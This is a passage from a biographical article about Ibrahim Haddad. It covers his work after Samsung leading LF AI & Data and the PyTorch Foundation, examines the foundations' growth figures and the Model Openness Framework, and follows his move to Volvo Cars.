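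Phoronix's *Samsung Open-Source Group Reportedly Shuts Down* goes further than "restructuring" and describes the whole group as closed. The group still existed that May, when the kernel maintainer Shuah Khan signed a message as a member of it. Khan (2018) was removing the group's e-mail address from the kernel's maintainer list, citing "IT infrastructure changes at Samsung". Carvalho Chehab also gave up a Samsung open-source address, but said that Samsung still employed him and paid for the work. So Samsung was still paying for some kernel development when it changed the group's computer systems, and some of its developers may have stayed after the group closed.

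Samsung also kept an open-source group in Korea. In September 2019 a vice president of its networks business told Samsung's press office that the Open Source Group at Samsung Research, the company's central research arm, was active in Linux Foundation networking projects. Engineers from that group appeared in another Samsung interview in 2020. The closure therefore seems to have affected the international team that Haddad had built from Silicon Valley, while the Korean group continued.

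Haddad returned to the Linux Foundation around this time. He may have left Samsung because of the closure, but he told Batakji only that he had learned not to get too comfortable in any job and to move when he stopped learning.

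## Leading LF AI &amp; Data and the PyTorch Foundation

Haddad was back at the Linux Foundation by 13 December 2018, when its press release *LF Deep Learning Welcomes Horovod Distributed Training Framework as Newest Project* (2018) quoted him as Director of Research. By 21 February 2019 he was executive director of LF Deep Learning, the foundation's umbrella body for AI projects (Linux Foundation, 2019). The foundation announced that day that Ericsson, his first employer, had joined LF Deep Learning as a member.

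He led the organization for about six years, during which it changed its name twice, the second time to LF AI & Data. From September 2022 to June 2024 he also ran the PyTorch Foundation. When Batakji interviewed him, he was working from Lebanon, near LAU's Byblos campus, with colleagues in many time zones.

### Why competitors share a foundation

A vendor-neutral foundation hosts software projects so that no single company controls them. Horovod, the project in the December 2018 press release, illustrates why companies want this. Uber wrote it to train neural networks on many graphics processors at once, and found it roughly twice as fast as TensorFlow's standard method. Alibaba, Amazon and NVIDIA were also using it, and Amazon, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA had contributed code, though the project was still small, with 175 changes by 26 people. While Uber owned Horovod, it could have rejected their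 changes or released later versions under a different licence. Once a foundation owns a project, other companies have less reason to keep their engineers from contributing.

Members' fees support the foundation's work, and the level of membership determines how much say a company gets. Premier members have seats on the governing board, the technical advisory council and the outreach committee. General membership is for companies that want to show their support, and associate membership is for approved non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies. The technical advisory council decides which projects the foundation accepts, and each project makes its own technical decisions.

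In February 2019 the board consisted of Amdocs, AT&T, Baidu, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Tech Mahindra, Tencent and ZTE. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE all sell telecom network equipment and compete for the same customers. Ericsson was already working with AT&T and Orange to use AI in 5G networks through Acumos, a platform for building and sharing AI applications. Haddad had seen a similar arrangement at OSDL, where competing telecom suppliers agreed on what they needed from Linux. This time the members shared code as well as requirements.

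The foundation is neutral in the sense that no single member can run it. Its premier members still pay for more influence than anyone else has. According to LF AI & Data (2020), premier membership is meant for companies that bring in their own projects, so a company can propose a project to a council on which it has a seat. Other members can object, which is some protection, but a developer whose employer isn't a member has no seat from which to object.

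### The merger and the growth figures

LF Deep Learning became the LF AI Foundation in May 2019 because its projects covered more than deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In its announcement, the foundation said its "landscape", a chart of open-source AI projects in general, had grown from 80 to more than 170 projects in six months. Some of that growth may have come from staff adding projects that already existed. The foundation itself hosted about five projects.

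In October 2020, LF AI merged with ODPi to form LF AI & Data. ODPi was a Linux Foundation body for big data that had started five years earlier around Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data on clusters. In the Linux Foundation's *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry’s Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments* (2020), Haddad gave two reasons for the merger. LF AI already hosted several data projects, which would work better with the AI projects if one body looked after both, and members would spend less on supporting them.

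| Date | Members | Hosted projects |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2018 | 9 | 1 |
| October 2020, just before the merger | 25 | 20 |
| October 2020, just after the merger | no comparable figure | 22 |
| December 2020 | 40 | no figure |
| End of 2024 | 75 | 67 |

The merger accounts for only two of the projects, Egeria and OpenDS4All. Its effect on membership is less clear, since the foundation named 11 new members with the merger, including Cloudera, Databricks and ING Bank, but did not say which of them came from ODPi. Membership rose from 25 to 40 in about two months, almost as much as in the previous two years. Part of that rise must be ordinary recruitment, because members such as Broadcom and XPRIZE joined in the second half of the year but were not in the merger announcement.

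Haddad said in October 2020 that LF AI was adding a project a month. This slightly overstated the pace, since the foundation had hosted about five projects in February 2019 and had gained 15 in the 20 months since. It gained a net 45 projects in the 50 months from the merger to the end of 2024, and LF AI & Data (2024), its annual report, counts 11 new ones that year. The pace was therefore fairly steady, even though public interest in AI grew sharply after 2022.

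These figures don't measure Haddad's effect. The first row of the table predates him, and the foundation already had three projects when Horovod joined. Companies also had their own reasons to give projects away, and the Linux Foundation was an obvious place to take them long before he returned. Judging his contribution would require knowing which members and projects would have joined under another director, and nobody knows that.

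The counts are also a poor measure of how the foundation was doing. The 67 projects include some at the earliest stage, sandbox, such as Databricks's Unity Catalog, a tool for managing data and AI models. A project just started by a few people counts as much as one that thousands of companies depend on. Databricks is listed as a new member in both 2020 and 2024. It may have left and rejoined, or the foundation may have counted it as new when it moved from general to premier membership.

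The numbers of developers are even harder to compare. The foundation reported more than 1,300 active developers in 2020, and Haddad wrote in 2024 that more than 100,000 developers were contributing to its projects. The two figures probably count different things, because the second is more than 75 times the first, while the number of projects only about tripled. The later figure may include everyone who had ever reported a bug or submitted a change.

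### The PyTorch Foundation

PyTorch is a library for building and training neural networks. Meta released it in 2016 and controlled it for six years, during which more than 18,000 organisations used it. In September 2022, Meta handed it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, with Haddad as executive director, as reported in ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation*.

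The PyTorch Foundation's founding members were AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. AMD and NVIDIA sell competing chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run competing cloud services. Google had also developed TensorFlow, PyTorch's main rival. But all five of these companies had customers who expected PyTorch to run well on their chips or cloud services, so none would have wanted Meta to make every decision about it. Meta said that a board with varied members would make decisions openly "for many years to come".

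The transfer of PyTorch from Meta to the foundation made it safer for other companies to assign people to the project. It did not by itself bring in new contributors, and Meta's engineers could still do most of the work. Haddad's 2018 study had found that projects with a wider mix of contributors lasted longer, so whether other companies assigned people to PyTorch is a better test of the foundation than the list of companies on its board.

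On 11 June 2024 the PyTorch Foundation (2024) announced Matt White as its new executive director. It reported "excellent growth" in contributors and members over its first two years, but gave no figures and didn't mention Haddad, who had led it for nearly all of that time. White was already the Linux Foundation's general manager of AI and had directed the Generative AI Commons, a group within LF AI & Data.

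Haddad set up the PyTorch Foundation and ran it for its first 21 months. PyTorch was its only project at the start. It now also hosts vLLM, which runs trained models; DeepSpeed, which makes training more efficient; and Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines. The foundation later credited its expansion to White's two years in charge.

### Grading how open a model is

Haddad, White and five co-authors proposed grading AI models by how much their makers release and under what licences. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) was a response to companies that called their models open source after publishing little more than the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The licence often restricted what people could do with them. Open-source licences also fit parameters badly, because they were written for code and parameters are data. On Hugging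 Face, a site for sharing models, about 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no licence, which leaves users without clear permission to reuse them.

The framework lists 17 components of a model release and defines three classes. Class III requires the model's architecture, final parameters and basic documentation under open licences, so that anyone can adapt the model or build a product on it. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, which lets outsiders check its maker's benchmark results. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and copies of the parameters saved during training. Co-author Le Hors (2026) says in a talk, *MOT*, that others can then try to reproduce a similar model. LF AI & Data announced that Aquila-VL-2B, from the Chinese research institute BAAI, was the first model to get a Class I rating.

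The framework's all-or-nothing licence test can produce odd results. The research collaboration BigScience developed the language model BLOOM in the open, but BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, so White and colleagues class it as "source-available" rather than "open". A model that a company developed in private can still qualify as open, even if the company publishes only the Class III components. The European Open Source AI Index, by contrast, treats openness as a matter of degree across several dimensions.

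White and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the open-source movement has always treated software as either open or not, and that their classes measure only how complete an open release is. This is a reasonable answer for a company deciding whether it may put a model in a product. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how a model was trained, because a restrictive licence on the parameters alone keeps a model out of all three classes, even if its makers have published their training code and data.

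The paper contradicts itself on training data, which is a more awkward problem. Its table of licences accepts datasets under any licence or none, but its limitations section says that data must have an open licence. Le Hors's slides also require an open licence for every component. A model whose training data is published without a licence could therefore reach Class I under one reading but not the other. The stricter rule would keep many models out of Class I, because a company may have no right to put an open licence on text or images that belong to other people.

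Model makers grade their own releases with a free online tool, and anyone who disagrees can file a dispute. White and colleagues rely on the makers' honesty and argue that false claims would damage a maker's reputation. Samsung's exFAT driver had passed the company's own licence check despite containing GPL code, so honesty alone may not be enough. By 2025, when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS listed *The Model Openness Framework*, White and colleagues had also launched the Open MDW License, a permissive licence written for AI models. It gives makers an alternative to software licences, since models aren't software.

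### Haddad's views on AI

Haddad told Batakji that AI was already "mostly open source in terms of software building blocks". He was tracking the 400 projects he considered critical to open-source AI, and said they produced a million new lines of "deployment-ready" code every week, more than any one company could match. A line count is a poor measure of how much of the code is new or useful. His stronger argument is that companies can share the cost of software they all need and compete on what they build with it, a case he had been making since his years at Ericsson.

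Haddad overstated PyTorch's reach when he said that it powers every company developing large language models, since Google trains its Gemini models with its own software, JAX. A company can also use PyTorch to train a closed model, keeping the parameters and data secret and selling access over the internet. LF AI & Data acknowledged in its 2024 report that open source was underrepresented in generative AI compared with proprietary models, and named complicated licensing as one difficulty. In his foreword to the report, Haddad still presents open source as a way to make advanced AI more accessible. It can do that, but it depends on companies choosing to release their models.

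Haddad said that the first AI rules were "subpar" because the regulators were poorly informed, and that many AI companies were doing their best to explain how coding works. He spoke more favourably of "the AI Act in the US" for sorting AI into tiers by risk. The AI Act is a European Union law, so either Haddad misspoke or the mistake came in when the interview was shortened for publication. He expected regulation to keep changing and named no rule that he wanted to add or remove. His account of the companies was charitable, since they also lobby for rules that suit them. Several of the largest were paying members of the foundations he had led.

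He expected AI to eliminate some "transactional" jobs, which need little critical thinking or empathy, over the next few years. He saw it as an assistant that would help other workers do their jobs better. He mentioned prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models, as an example of a new job, but said it was too early to tell whether AI would create as many jobs as it eliminated.

Haddad blamed hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, mainly on data, and recommended training on better and more relevant material. Better data reduces these errors but does not eliminate them, because a language model generates text that is likely to follow from what came before. It can therefore combine accurate information into a false answer, or generate a plausible answer with no information to support it.

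The interview doesn't cover catastrophic risk from AI or whether companies should release the parameters of very powerful models. White and colleagues briefly discuss the second question, naming disinformation, illegal content and security weaknesses as risks of open models. They also note that a developer cannot take a model back or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. As benefits, they list outside auditing, adaptation to more languages and gains for science, and they cite a review that found the benefits greater than the risks.

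"The Model Openness Framework" calls the balance between benefits and risks a "critical challenge" and leaves AI safety outside its scope. A model can therefore reach Class I whether or not it is safe to release. The paper has seven authors, so it is weak evidence of Haddad's own views on the most dangerous models, beyond his willingness to sign a paper that favours openness in general.

### From the foundation to Volvo Cars

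Haddad was still general manager of LF AI & Data when he wrote the foreword at the end of 2024. He left the Linux Foundation in 2025, though the exact date is not public. Mark Collier, a co-founder of the cloud-software project OpenStack, became executive director of LF AI & Data that year, after OpenStack's foundation merged with the Linux Foundation. In 2026 Collier also succeeded White at the PyTorch Foundation, and he now leads both bodies, as Haddad did from 2022 to 2024.

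By late 2025 OpenForum Europe listed Haddad as Head of Infotainment at Volvo Cars. Infotainment covers the screens and software that drivers use for navigation, music, phone calls and the like. The job is related to his earlier work, since in-car systems were one of the intended uses of MeeGo, the mobile Linux project he worked on at the Linux Foundation in 2010. No later public mention of the job has turned up, and it is unclear whether he still holds it in December 2026.
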